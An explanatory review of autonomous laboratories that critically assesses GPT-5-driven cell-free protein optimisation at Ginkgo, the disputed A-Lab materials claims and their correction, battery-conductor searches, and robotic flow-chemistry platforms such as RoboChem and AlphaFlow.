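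None of these figures shows how much customers pay for remote experiments alone. Still, Lilly sold its cloud laboratory and Novo is buying machines for its own site, which suggests that some large companies prefer to own their automation. A university group that cannot afford its own robots has more reason to rent, but it has less money to spend than a large company.

Governments may therefore be important customers. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend up to $100 million on a network of programmable cloud laboratories. According to NSF, in 2026 it awarded 20 teams $380 million over four years, and the Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding about $20 million for open data and publishing. Carnegie Mellon will receive up to $20 million, and Boston University (2026) reports an award of the same size.

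Part of the money will pay to automate existing equipment. At Georgia Tech, about 38 of the 160 machines in a materials and manufacturing facility are approaching autonomous operation, and the goal is more than 100. That could still leave more than a third of the machines out of the automated workflows.

### The reaction and the plate

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A laboratory breaks open bacteria, collects the mixture of molecular machinery they contained, called lysate, and adds DNA that encodes the desired protein. The lysate also needs amino acids, salts, an energy source and other chemicals, and the best amount of each depends on the others. The method lets researchers test new proteins quickly, but the ingredients are expensive.

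In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so a plate reader can measure the yield in each well from its brightness.

GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates. Each had 78 different mixtures in four copies, which took up 312 wells. Another 48 wells held known amounts of the protein, for converting brightness into grams, and the remaining 24 were available for controls. The robots then made each 20-microlitre reaction as follows:

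1. A bulk dispenser put 2 microlitres of a basic buffer into every well.
2. An acoustic dispenser added up to 11 microlitres of the ingredients that GPT-5 had chosen.
3. A liquid handler added 2 microlitres of DNA.
4. The bulk dispenser added 5 microlitres of lysate.
5. An incubator kept the sealed plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
6. The bulk dispenser diluted the wells, and a plate reader measured the fluorescence.

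Before any of this, GPT-5's design had to pass a schema, a set of coded rules defining a valid plate. The schema checked the layout, the controls, the number of copies, whether each ingredient was in stock, and whether the machines could dispense the requested volumes. Because some designs failed these checks, the researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

Only two of the 480 plates that ran in the main rounds had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more than 20 microlitres. In the other, its code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose. The researchers added a rule to prevent the first error from happening again. The schema probably explains much of the low error rate, although it checked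 only whether a mixture could be made, so a useless one could pass.

### The six rounds

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from Step 0 to Step 5.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started from general knowledge |
| Step 1 | 32 | It received the results of Step 0 |
| Step 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that it had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, analysis tools, a rival group's preprint and more detailed data |
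| Step 4 | 62 | Much the same as Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | Graders' criteria rewarded thorough analysis and varied mixtures |

These 480 plates tested 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures to the six rounds, but in the paper those are totals for the whole project.

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round, and the biggest improvement came in Step 3. By then, staff had switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing lysate. GPT-5 could also now search the literature and read the preprint by Olsen and colleagues, who held the previous record. Because these changes coincided, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

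Before it saw the preprint, GPT-5 identified nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, as a large part of the cost, and suggested cheaper precursors as well as ribose and potassium phosphate. Several of these were important to Olsen's recipe, and the best final recipes also used some of GPT-5's other suggestions. This is reasonable evidence that the model contributed relevant biochemistry, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation can only vary the ingredients on the list it receives.

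It is less clear that GPT-5 was a better optimiser than Bayesian optimisation or a random search, because Smith and colleagues did not run either method for comparison. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a principal investigator and scored the designs. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs continued to fall in the two rounds without scoring.

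GPT-5's summaries of the later rounds gave plausible explanations for what had worked. In Step 5, for example, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap chemical that may stabilise RNA, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for the others. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it more often to recipes that were already good. The researchers say these explanations still need experimental tests.

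### What people did

According to the paper, human work in the laboratory was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. It credits eight people with preparing lysate, seven with making the DNA template, five with mixing stock solutions and eight with loading the machines and doing the manual experiments, though some people had more than one job. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. Six others monitored the cloud laboratory remotely.

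Preparing lysate alone meant growing bacteria overnight, moving them to a larger fermenter, collecting and washing the cells, freezing them, breaking them open and spinning out the debris. Robots then dispensed the lysate into a plate in only a few seconds.

Ginkgo's staff also wrote every protocol in Catalyst. They chose not to let GPT-5 do this so that it would explore mixtures instead of debugging robot instructions. Other staff wrote the schema and the code that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory.

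The most important repair came during Step 0, when the four copies of a mixture often gave very different yields, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook, and staff tested the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the acoustic dispenser could measure them more accurately, replaced one sugar, and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline to stop solids from forming. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

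This probably helped GPT-5 learn much more from each plate. With a variation of 40%, the average of four copies has a standard error of 20%, so a recipe that is truly 15% better can easily look worse. With a variation of 17%, the standard error is 8.5%. Without the repair, the robots could have produced data just as fast, but much of it would have been little use for choosing the next plate.

OpenAI lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the project's limitations. Ginkgo Bioworks wrote in its press release that the system worked "with minimal human involvement", which is a fair description of a plate once it was running but not of the project as a whole.

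### How $698 became $422

Protein made with the best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated for Olsen's recipe. The table compares the two recipes, and its costs per litre are calculated from figures in the paper.

| | Olsen's recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
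| Protein, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. Olsen's recipe contains 30% lysate and has a DNA concentration of 8.7 units. The Ginkgo protocol fixed these at 25% and 5 units for every mixture, so GPT-5 did not choose either amount. If Olsen's recipe had kept its yield with these smaller amounts, it would have cost about $562 per gram, which is about half of the way from $698 to $422. Savings on other ingredients would have brought it to about $535, and the higher yield accounts for the rest.

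That does not mean the protocol's developers deserve half the credit, because a reaction with less lysate would normally make less protein, and GPT-5's recipe made more. But Ginkgo's improved lysate and DNA may also have raised the yield. The paper takes Olsen's yield from that group's own publication, so the two recipes were run in different laboratories with different batches of lysate. Running them side by side with the same lysate would have better tested GPT-5's contribution.

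The $422 is also a calculated cost of ingredients. To keep the comparison fair, Smith and colleagues used Olsen's unit prices for lysate and DNA, and left out labour and machines. They argue that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. This seems doubtful for their own project. If all 580 plates were full, they held about 4.5 litres of reaction mixture, which would cost around $7,500 at Olsen's price per litre. The early mixtures probably cost more, and plates and wasted liquid add to the total, but six months of work by a large team must have cost far more than $7,500. The argument may hold for a routine experiment that the laboratory repeats many times.

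### Tubes, plates and other proteins

The $422 cost is for reactions in 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. Such reactions get more oxygen than those in small wells and usually make more protein. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth of its yield in tubes. At that yield, a gram would cost about $4,400.

The plates were therefore an imperfect guide to the final measurement. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in 384-well plates. Six selected recipes are not enough to establish how well the two measurements agree across thousands of mixtures, but drug screening has the same problem of predictive validity. GPT-5 could test far more recipes in plates than anyone could in tubes, but some of the best recipes for tubes may have performed too poorly in plates to reach the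 final test.

The results in plates were better than the headline suggests. Another finalist cost $430 per gram in tubes and made 0.72 grams per litre in 384-well plates, nearly three times the 0.25 estimated for Olsen's recipe. Its eight copies varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.38, but the improvement is probably real. The recipe could be useful to other automated laboratories, which mostly work with plates.

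The researchers also tried one of the finalists on 12 other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine of the 12. The green protein is easy to measure and was the only one GPT-5 worked on, so each new protein may need further optimisation. Ginkgo nevertheless began selling the improved reaction mixture in February 2026.

### Five days of incubation in six months

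Each round depended on the results of the one before, so the project needed at least six incubations in a row. At 20 hours each, these would take five days of the six months. Even at 30 hours each, they would take seven and a half days.

The dispensers filled the plates in each round one after another, so the plates did not all start together. The paper does not report how many plates the laboratory could start in a day. If it was 20, starting all 480 would take 24 days, and the six incubations would bring that to 29 days. Filling and incubating the plates would then account for about a sixth of the experiment's duration.

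Smith and colleagues do not break down the other five months, but their paper describes work that probably filled them. Staff had to investigate the variation between copies, reformulate stocks, order the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, redesign the DNA, improve the lysate, write code and run tests by hand. The plates also had to share the machines with other experiments. GPT-5's analysis may have taken some time too, but a faster model would not have sped up fermentation or deliveries.

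The work did speed up, from about two plates a day in Steps 0 to 2 (242 plates in about four months) to nearly four a day in Steps 3 to 5 (238 plates in two months). By then, staff could reuse the protocols, the schema and most of the stock solutions. A second project on the same reaction could probably start at the faster rate or a higher one. A different kind of experiment would need new protocols, rules for valid designs and fixes for whatever went wrong, so its first months might be about as slow as this project's.

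## Berkeley's A-Lab and the dispute over its results

Ginkgo's robots worked with liquids, which pumps and sound can move in exact amounts. Many battery materials and ceramics are made from powders, which are harder for machines to handle because they differ in density, hardness and how easily they flow. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes such powders, bakes them and identifies the products. In 2023, its designers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists replied that none of the compounds was new, and the designers corrected their paper in January 2026.

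### One powder's route through the laboratory

One of the targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took it from the Materials Project, a database of known and computed materials that lists each compound's calculated energy. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

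The researchers looked for compounds that were stable or nearly stable and that the database did not list as already made. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compositions that appeared in two collections of experimental results, which left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would survive in air, and the researchers chose the ones whose starting powders were easy to obtain.

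The first recipes came from models trained on 33,343 procedures in published papers. One model found known compounds similar to the target and selected their starting powders, much as a chemist would. Another predicted the baking temperature. The software proposed up to five recipes per target and gave them all the same average temperature so that they could share a furnace.

Robots then carried out each recipe:

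1. An automatic balance dispensed the powders into a plastic vial.
2. A centrifuge mixed them with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls for nine minutes.
3. A pipette moved the slurry into a crucible, where it dried.
4. A robot arm put up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces, which held the final temperature for four hours.
5. Another arm had the cooled product shaken with a ceramic ball to grind it, then sieved and flattened the powder.
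6. An X-ray diffractometer scanned the powder for eight minutes.

The scan gives a pattern of peaks. A neural network suggested which compounds could have produced it, and a second program checked them by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern a proposed mixture of crystals should give, then adjusts details such as atomic spacing until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. It also estimates how much of each compound is in the powder. The software counted a recipe as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

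The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ fell short of this. The software then tried the same powders at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which compounds formed on the way. The powders could turn into iron phosphate and calcium phosphate, which have little tendency to react further because turning them into the target releases only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The software found a route through a different intermediate compound. The last step of that route releases 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

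The software also recorded such reactions. If a new recipe produced the same intermediates as a failed one, the software did not test the new recipe at higher temperatures. This reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets.

### The 2023 claim and the objections

The original paper reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%. The researchers made two more by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them again, for a total of 43.

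Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their groups examined all 43. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that none had been new when the paper came out. For the 36 compounds that reportedly made up more than half of their samples, they found these problems, with some compounds having more than one:

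| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The poor fits are partly due to automation. A program usually judges a fit by a single number for the total mismatch. A peak with a slightly wrong shape can add as much to that number as a peak that the proposed crystals do not explain. An expert would worry much more about the unexplained peak, since it could mean the sample contains something else or the proposed structure is wrong.

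For example, the published fit for a compound of barium, zirconium and tin left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted starting materials and two known compounds. They acknowledge that their own fits are not definitive, because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But a claim to have made a new compound needs evidence that known compounds cannot explain the pattern equally well, and the original paper did not provide that evidence for most of the 43.

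The A-Lab's strongest result was CaFe₂P₂O₉. The critics were convinced that the lab had made it, but other chemists had already reported the compound. The critics also accepted that the lab had probably made two other known compounds, which gave a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5%.

### Why diffraction can miss the difference

The most common problem, affecting two-thirds of the 36 compounds, began with the predictions. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. Standard energy calculations can't easily represent this disorder, because they need a whole atom of one element at each position. The Materials Project therefore lists ordered versions, in which each metal has its own positions. If chemists have made only the disordered version, the ordered one can look like a stable compound that nobody has made.

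The A-Lab's target MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, was an ordered version of a known compound with the same composition, in which magnesium and nickel are shuffled. The positions of the peaks in a diffraction pattern depend on the size and symmetry of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Ordering often adds peaks, but in this crystal it adds none and changes the heights only slightly. Peak heights can also change for unrelated reasons, such as grains lining up when the robot flattens the powder.

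A good match with the ordered structure is therefore almost no evidence against the shuffled one. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern adequately with the known compound and 2% nickel oxide. They acknowledged that very careful measurements of the peak heights might reveal ordering, but the A-Lab paper contained none, so they preferred the explanation that needed no new material.

Diffraction can settle other cases. An ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has none. The spacing of the atoms does fit a disordered crystal with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. The laboratory had apparently made the right composition without the ordered structure, and chemists have studied such disordered mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxide for many years.

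### The correction and the remaining disagreement

After the correction, the main figures changed as follows:

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Materials, according to the title | "Novel" | "Inorganic" |

Szymanski and colleagues refitted all the patterns by hand. They say that in each of the 36 successes, the data fit satisfactorily only if the sample contains the target. In the four inconclusive cases, the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds. (These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, which included the two compounds made with human help and left out seven present in smaller amounts.)

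The corrected paper also says that the targets were "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe software. It acknowledges that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them. This is a large concession, but the paper's summary line still says that the A-Lab "discovered" 41 novel compounds.

The two groups still differ on what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version as a success, because the calculations could only have predicted an ordered one. Leeman and colleagues had rejected this argument in 2024 because ordering can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and catalytic performance. For a compound like MgTi₂NiO₆, the groups may agree on what the A-Lab made and disagree only on whether it was the target.

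For the compounds with poor fits, the disagreement is about the facts. The manual check is better evidence than the original automatic one, but the same group did it using the same diffraction data. The critics had asked for purer samples and for measurements of which elements each compound contained, which would be more convincing than another fit.

The A-Lab's results are more impressive as a test of automated synthesis than as a discovery of materials. The lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and about 30% of them produced their targets. The recipe models' first suggestions led to 30 of the 36 successes, and the closed loop accounted for the other six.

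Leeman and colleagues also warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to analyse its samples. At an hour per pattern, an expert would take almost nine working weeks to analyse the 353 patterns that A-Lab produced in 17 days. Faster checking may repeat the mistakes of 2023, which a closed loop would then use to choose its next experiments.

### Lithium conductors in a glovebox

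The original A-Lab works in open air, which would ruin many battery materials. The newer version in the glovebox searched for chlorides that conduct lithium ions and could replace the liquid electrolyte in a battery. Its furnaces can heat at most about 14 samples a day, so the search's 352 samples needed at least 26 days. Fei and colleagues report that the campaign took 53 days, from early November to late December 2025.

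The slower pace is unsurprising because people had to measure each product before the software could use the result, and the shared heating programmes may have left some furnace places empty.

People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones. Software agents based on GPT-5 designed the other 263. One kind of agent looked for surprising results and proposed experiments to explain them, while another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new mixtures. A sample counted as successful if it conducted well and consisted mostly of the intended type of crystal.

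The success rate rose from 1.33% (one success) in the agents' first 75 samples to 5.33% (four successes) in their last 75. This increase could easily be luck. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

Individual cases are better evidence that the agents helped. An early sample containing manganese and scandium conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre. An agent detected signs of unreacted powder in the diffraction pattern and raised the baking temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. A closely related mixture then reached 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre, the best result of the campaign. The agent made this change without anyone having to notice the problem, though a chemist might well have tried the same thing.

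Another good conductor, with four metals besides lithium, always contained 15% to 30% of an unwanted compound. The agents tried several times to remove it but never did so while keeping the conductivity high. Fei and colleagues suspect that the unwanted compound caused the high conductivity.

The automatic analysis was better than in 2023 but still made mistakes. When the researchers rechecked every diffraction pattern by hand, they found that the software had identified the main compounds but sometimes missed minor ones or attributed a single peak to several similar crystals. They also revised the conductivity values of 13 samples during the campaign after finding problems in the analysis.

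Atomic ordering was a problem again. The agents often suggested that the arrangement of the metal atoms explained differences in conductivity, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this, and better reasoning by a language model can't replace the missing measurement.

### A thousand pairs of powders

In *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the group used the original A-Lab for a task that suits it better and didn't require anyone to claim that a product was new. They heated every possible pair of 46 common starting powders, making 1,035 samples. They wanted to record what happened, including when nothing did, because published papers mostly describe recipes that worked.

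The temperatures came from Tammann's rule, a guideline that two powders start to react at about two-thirds of the lower melting point, measured from absolute zero. A second paper, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), reports the results. The robots could not recover 26 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded nine more because of poor fits. Of the remaining 1,000 pairs, about 75% did not form a compound containing material from both powders. Each sample spent only an hour at its final temperature, so the experiment may have missed some slow reactions, but the rule clearly gives too low a temperature in many cases.

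The group then trained a statistical model on the A-Lab's results and hundreds from the published literature to predict the temperature at which a reaction would start. On 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, its average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. With the A-Lab's data alone, the error was 180 °C, worse than the simple rule's.

One likely reason is that the A-Lab heated each pair at only one temperature. If a pair reacts at 600 °C, the reaction could have started at 590 °C or at 300 °C. Heating the same pairs at several temperatures would probably improve the model more than adding many new pairs, although it would take several times as many samples.

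The dataset also took a lot of expert time. People checked every automatic fit and redid the ones they thought were wrong. Two experts then independently scored the fit for each of the 1,351 diffraction scans, and a third decided when they disagreed. This is a reasonable way to avoid another dispute, but it means the robots produced data faster than software alone could interpret it reliably.

### Sodium conductors and the next check on composition

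In September 2026, the group reported a search for sodium-ion conductors in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026). Their software scored each possible mixture with formulas based on earlier calculations and experiments. For instance, one formula estimated whether the desired crystal would form, and another whether it would conduct well. After each sample, the software penalised mixtures with more of the elements that had ended up in unwanted compounds. The group did not use Bayesian optimisation because they thought it would need too many samples to get started.

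The A-Lab made 62 initial mixtures, and the desired crystal was the main product in 12 of them. The software then redesigned 16 mixtures. Of these, 11 were as pure as before or purer, three were less pure, and two no longer formed the desired crystal. The researchers chose mixtures for this second round in multiples of eight because each furnace holds eight samples.

Across all 78 trials, 23 had the desired crystal as their main product. Rendy and colleagues call 18 of these promising because a formula predicts high conductivity, but they measured the conductivity of only six samples. Of the three predicted to conduct well, two did, at 0.7 and 0.3 millisiemens per centimetre, and one reached only 0.01. The other three measured 0.06 or below. The formula therefore seems useful, though six samples are too few to say how many of the 18 would conduct well.

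Because the automatic fits often missed impurities, the researchers also calculated how much of each diffraction pattern the desired crystal could account for, and rejected samples whose atomic spacing was too far from the prediction. For the six samples they measured, they repeated the fitting by hand and used an electron microscope to identify the elements in the crystals. The critics had asked for this kind of evidence in 2024. Rendy and colleagues recommend automatically measuring the composition of every sample, which would make the closed loop more reliable.

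### What people still do

In the original A-Lab, people load the vials, crucibles and bottles of powder and clean the diffractometer's sample holders. They also grind some powders in advance so that the dispenser can handle them. For the pairwise dataset, the researchers dropped six powders that absorbed too much moisture or were unsafe to handle.

The battery studies required more manual work because diffraction identifies a material but doesn't show how well it conducts. Robots made the materials in both searches, but people prepared them for the most important test, which measured conductivity. In the glovebox version, someone carries each sealed sample to the diffractometer outside, packs more of the powder into a test cell, puts the cell in a press and measures the thickness of the pellet. For the sodium conductors, people pressed the powder into pellets and baked them again.

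People also have to deal with failures. Scientific American describes nights when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, and the robots stop. An alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Szymanski and colleagues put the average rate of such exceptions at 3.9% over a year and a half. If that means 3.9% of samples, a laboratory handling 21 samples a day would have a problem on most days. If it means individual robot tasks, problems would be more frequent.

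Scientific American also says that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At 21 samples a day, that implies a person makes about one sample every five days. A chemist can put eight crucibles in a furnace too, so the comparison seems to overstate the robots' advantage unless it includes planning and analysis. If it includes analysis, it should also count the time experts spend checking the results.

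## Flow chemistry and microfluidics

Much of the A-Lab's machinery moves samples between instruments. In flow chemistry, pumps push dissolved chemicals through a tube, the chemicals react on the way, and a detector measures the product as it passes, so no machine has to pick anything up. Microfluidics does the same in channels usually less than a millimetre wide, often with the liquid divided into droplets.

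### Why tubes suit automation

To change the temperature of a flow reaction, software changes the setting of a heater. To change the mixture, it changes the speeds of the pumps that feed the tube. The pumps also determine how long the chemicals react. The average time that liquid spends in the reactor is called the residence time:

residence time = reactor volume ÷ flow rate

In a 3.95-millilitre reactor, a flow of 0.79 millilitres per minute gives a residence time of 5 minutes, and 1.98 millilitres per minute gives 2 minutes. In the dye example, temperature and catalyst would both be settings, like flow rate, so software could run all 45 combinations without a robot arm.

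Narrow tubes also give better control over the reaction. A tube 1 millimetre wide has about 40 square centimetres of wall for each millilitre of liquid, whereas a round flask 10 centimetres wide has about 0.6, so heat gets in and out of the tube much faster. Mixing is faster too, because molecules have less distance to travel. A small molecule in water takes roughly 5 seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimetre but about 14 hours to diffuse a centimetre, which is why chemists stir their flasks. Microreactors also use less material, because they cut the volume of a reaction from millilitres to microlitres (Alsaiari, 2025, *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*).

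Light-driven reactions gain the most from flow. If each half-millimetre of a coloured solution absorbs half of the light that enters it, a quarter of the light reaches the far side of a 1-millimetre tube, but only about a millionth gets through a centimetre, so most of a flask would be dark. *Automated self-optimization, intensification, and scale-up of photocatalysis in flow* (2024) lists uneven light absorption among the reasons these reactions are hard to optimise, repeat and scale up.

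### A robot arm that rebuilds the plumbing

Flow reactors have a drawback that microplates lack, because each synthesis needs its own arrangement of tubes. One drug may need a single heated reactor, and another may need two reactors with a separator between them. Chemists used to rebuild the system by hand for each process. Coley, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *A robotic platform for flow synthesis of organic compounds*, gave this job to a robot arm at MIT. Their system worked as follows:

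1. Software worked backwards from the target molecule to chemicals that a laboratory can buy. It drew on 163,723 rules extracted from published reactions and searched for no more than 30 seconds.
2. Other models suggested solvents and temperatures, and estimated whether each reaction would work.
3. Chemists refined the route and added at least the residence times, concentrations and proportions.
4. The arm took reactors and separators from storage, put them together in the right order and connected the tubes.
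5. Pumps ran the synthesis and rinsed the lines, and the arm put everything away.

The system made 15 drugs and drug-like molecules, including aspirin, lidocaine and warfarin, using eight routes and nine hardware arrangements. Runs took from two hours for the simplest product to about 68 hours for a group of compounds, according to The Robot Report.

The chemists' contribution was hard to automate because reaction databases did not record concentrations or the order in which reagents were added, and software could not predict accurately enough whether everything would stay dissolved in the tube. The system also did not use its results to choose further experiments, so it was not a self-driving laboratory in the sense used here. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, recalls that it worked "only within narrow boundaries".

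The arm is a good example of purpose-built automation. It could assemble many different processes because its designers had given every module the same kind of connection, much as the microplate gave screening a standard format. Newer software can also change the reactor itself. *Reac-Discovery* (2025) describes a system that designs a reactor's internal structure, 3D-prints it and then optimises the reaction inside it.

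### RoboChem and its cheaper successor

RoboChem, which Timothy Noël's group at the University of Amsterdam reported in 2024, runs light-driven reactions in a closed loop. Powerful LEDs illuminate the mixture as it flows through the reactor. An in-line NMR spectrometer identifies the products, and a machine-learning algorithm uses the result to choose the next reaction. According to AIhub (2024), the group still isolated and checked every molecule in its paper by hand. RoboChem records failed reactions as well as successful ones. In the University of Amsterdam's *Autonomous synthesis robot uses AI to speed up chemical discovery* (2024), Noël points out that failed reactions usually remain in handwritten notes, where no AI model can learn from them.

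The parts for RoboChem cost about $50,000, not counting the spectrometer, which was the most expensive component. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, RoboChem-Flex, which has 3D-printed parts and home-made pumps. An AI agent has since learned to run it. The cheapest version costs about $5,000 but has no analyser of its own. It collects the samples, and a person takes them to an instrument that the department already owns and feeds the results back to the software. This saves money for a university that has such an instrument, but the loop is no longer fully closed, and its speed depends on the person and the queue for the instrument.

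Each run uses 5 to 50 micromoles of material, or 1.5 to 15 milligrams of a molecule with a molecular weight of 300. The group tested the platform on several kinds of reaction and then repeated the best recipes on a larger scale, though still with no more than a millimole. These are four of the results:

| Reaction | Experiments in the search | Yield in the search | Yield when scaled up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
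| Adding a trifluoromethyl group | 50 | 71% | 70% |
| Adding an ethyl group | 57 | 58% | 42% |
| Replacing hydrogen with deuterium | 37 | About 70% | 52% |
| Joining two molecules in a ring | Up to 32 | Over 99% | 80% |

In the trifluoromethyl reaction, the software found its best recipe after 28 experiments and used most of the remaining ones to check that no other recipe was better. Other groups had reported yields of 71% in five hours and 64% in three minutes. RoboChem-Flex matched the 71% yield in two minutes, although the earlier chemists may not have cared much about saving time.

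Pilon and colleagues write that small-scale results can be "reliably translated" to the millimole scale, but the table only partly supports this. Purification probably explains some of the losses, because the larger-scale yields in the first three rows count only isolated product. It cannot explain the loss in the last row, where the chemists weighed the crude product.

The result of the deuterium search also depended on the limits that people set. The best recipe used the brightest light and the longest reaction time allowed, so a stronger lamp or a longer reaction might have done better.

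Reusing data gave a more promising result. The group first ran a long search for the best way to join one pair of molecules with a palladium catalyst. The statistical model then used those results as a starting point for a different pair and needed only eight new experiments to find a recipe with a 90% yield. If this works for many related reactions, each search would reduce the number of experiments needed in the next, whereas a faster pump would only shorten the current search.

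### AlphaFlow and the order of steps

Most of these searches adjust a recipe in which people have already set the order of the steps. AlphaFlow, built by Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University, also had to find the order. Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) used it to grow shells on quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. Chemists grow the shell in thin layers by adding reagents in turn and washing away the excess. With four liquids to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences.

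AlphaFlow works on a single 10-microlitre droplet. Pumps push the droplet back and forth to mix it, and a spectrometer measures the light it absorbs and emits. After a wash, a precisely timed burst of gas cuts off the waste liquid. The software then chooses the next addition by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from experience which actions lead to good results later. It looks four steps ahead because an addition that seems harmless at first can ruin the crystals two steps later.

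The system first tested every sequence of three additions, and 45% of them ruined the sample or made it unmeasurable. After 140 droplets and 920 additions, it settled on a repeating cycle of five additions instead of the usual seven. Over six cycles, the new method made dots that glowed 450% more brightly than those from the conventional method, which stopped growing the shell after three cycles.

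Part of this advantage came from the age of the starting solution of dots, which had been in use for weeks. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a solution less than two days old, both methods worked for all six cycles, though the new one still gave brighter dots. A recipe that tolerates ageing stock is useful in a machine that runs for weeks, but matters less to a chemist who can make a fresh batch. People had also chosen the four liquids and taken their concentrations from earlier work.

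Volk and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on the same problem in a simulation. Bayesian optimisation had to propose all 20 steps at once, and in 100 attempts it never found a workable set of conditions. Reinforcement learning found one after four attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as they acknowledge, because they had built the simulation from data that the reinforcement learning had collected.

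The savings in material are credible. Even if every addition were 10 microlitres, the 140 experiments would have used about 11 millilitres of liquid, not counting what was used to wash and fill the tubes. That is roughly the paper's assumed starting volume for a single experiment done by a chemist in a flask.

Volk and colleagues also say that AlphaFlow produces data as fast as more than 100 researchers, which is harder to reconcile with their other figures. They assume a chemist needs 30 minutes to start an experiment and 5 minutes for each addition. At that rate, one person could do the 140 experiments in about 147 hours, or less than four working weeks. The comparison with more than 100 researchers presumably counts measurements. In later work to fine-tune the amounts and times, the spectrometer took a reading on every pass of the droplet, so about 700 additions yielded data on more than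 9,000 conditions.

The university's publicity goes further, comparing 30 days of AlphaFlow's operation with 15 years of academic literature in a release reprinted in analytica-world's *Self-driven laboratory speeds chemical discovery*. NC State (2026) quotes Abolhasani comparing one day of work by Rainbow, another of the group's laboratories, with about seven years of literature. Rainbow can run up to 1,000 experiments a day, which is impressive by itself. But years of literature measure how long scientists have been publishing on a subject, including time spent on other work, and papers leave out most of the experiments behind them.

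### Changing the conditions without stopping

A flow reactor normally wastes much of its time on flushing. When the software changes a setting, the tube still contains liquid made under the old conditions, and the system must clear it before taking a measurement. If the residence time is 5 minutes and flushing takes three times as long, the reactor can test four conditions an hour.

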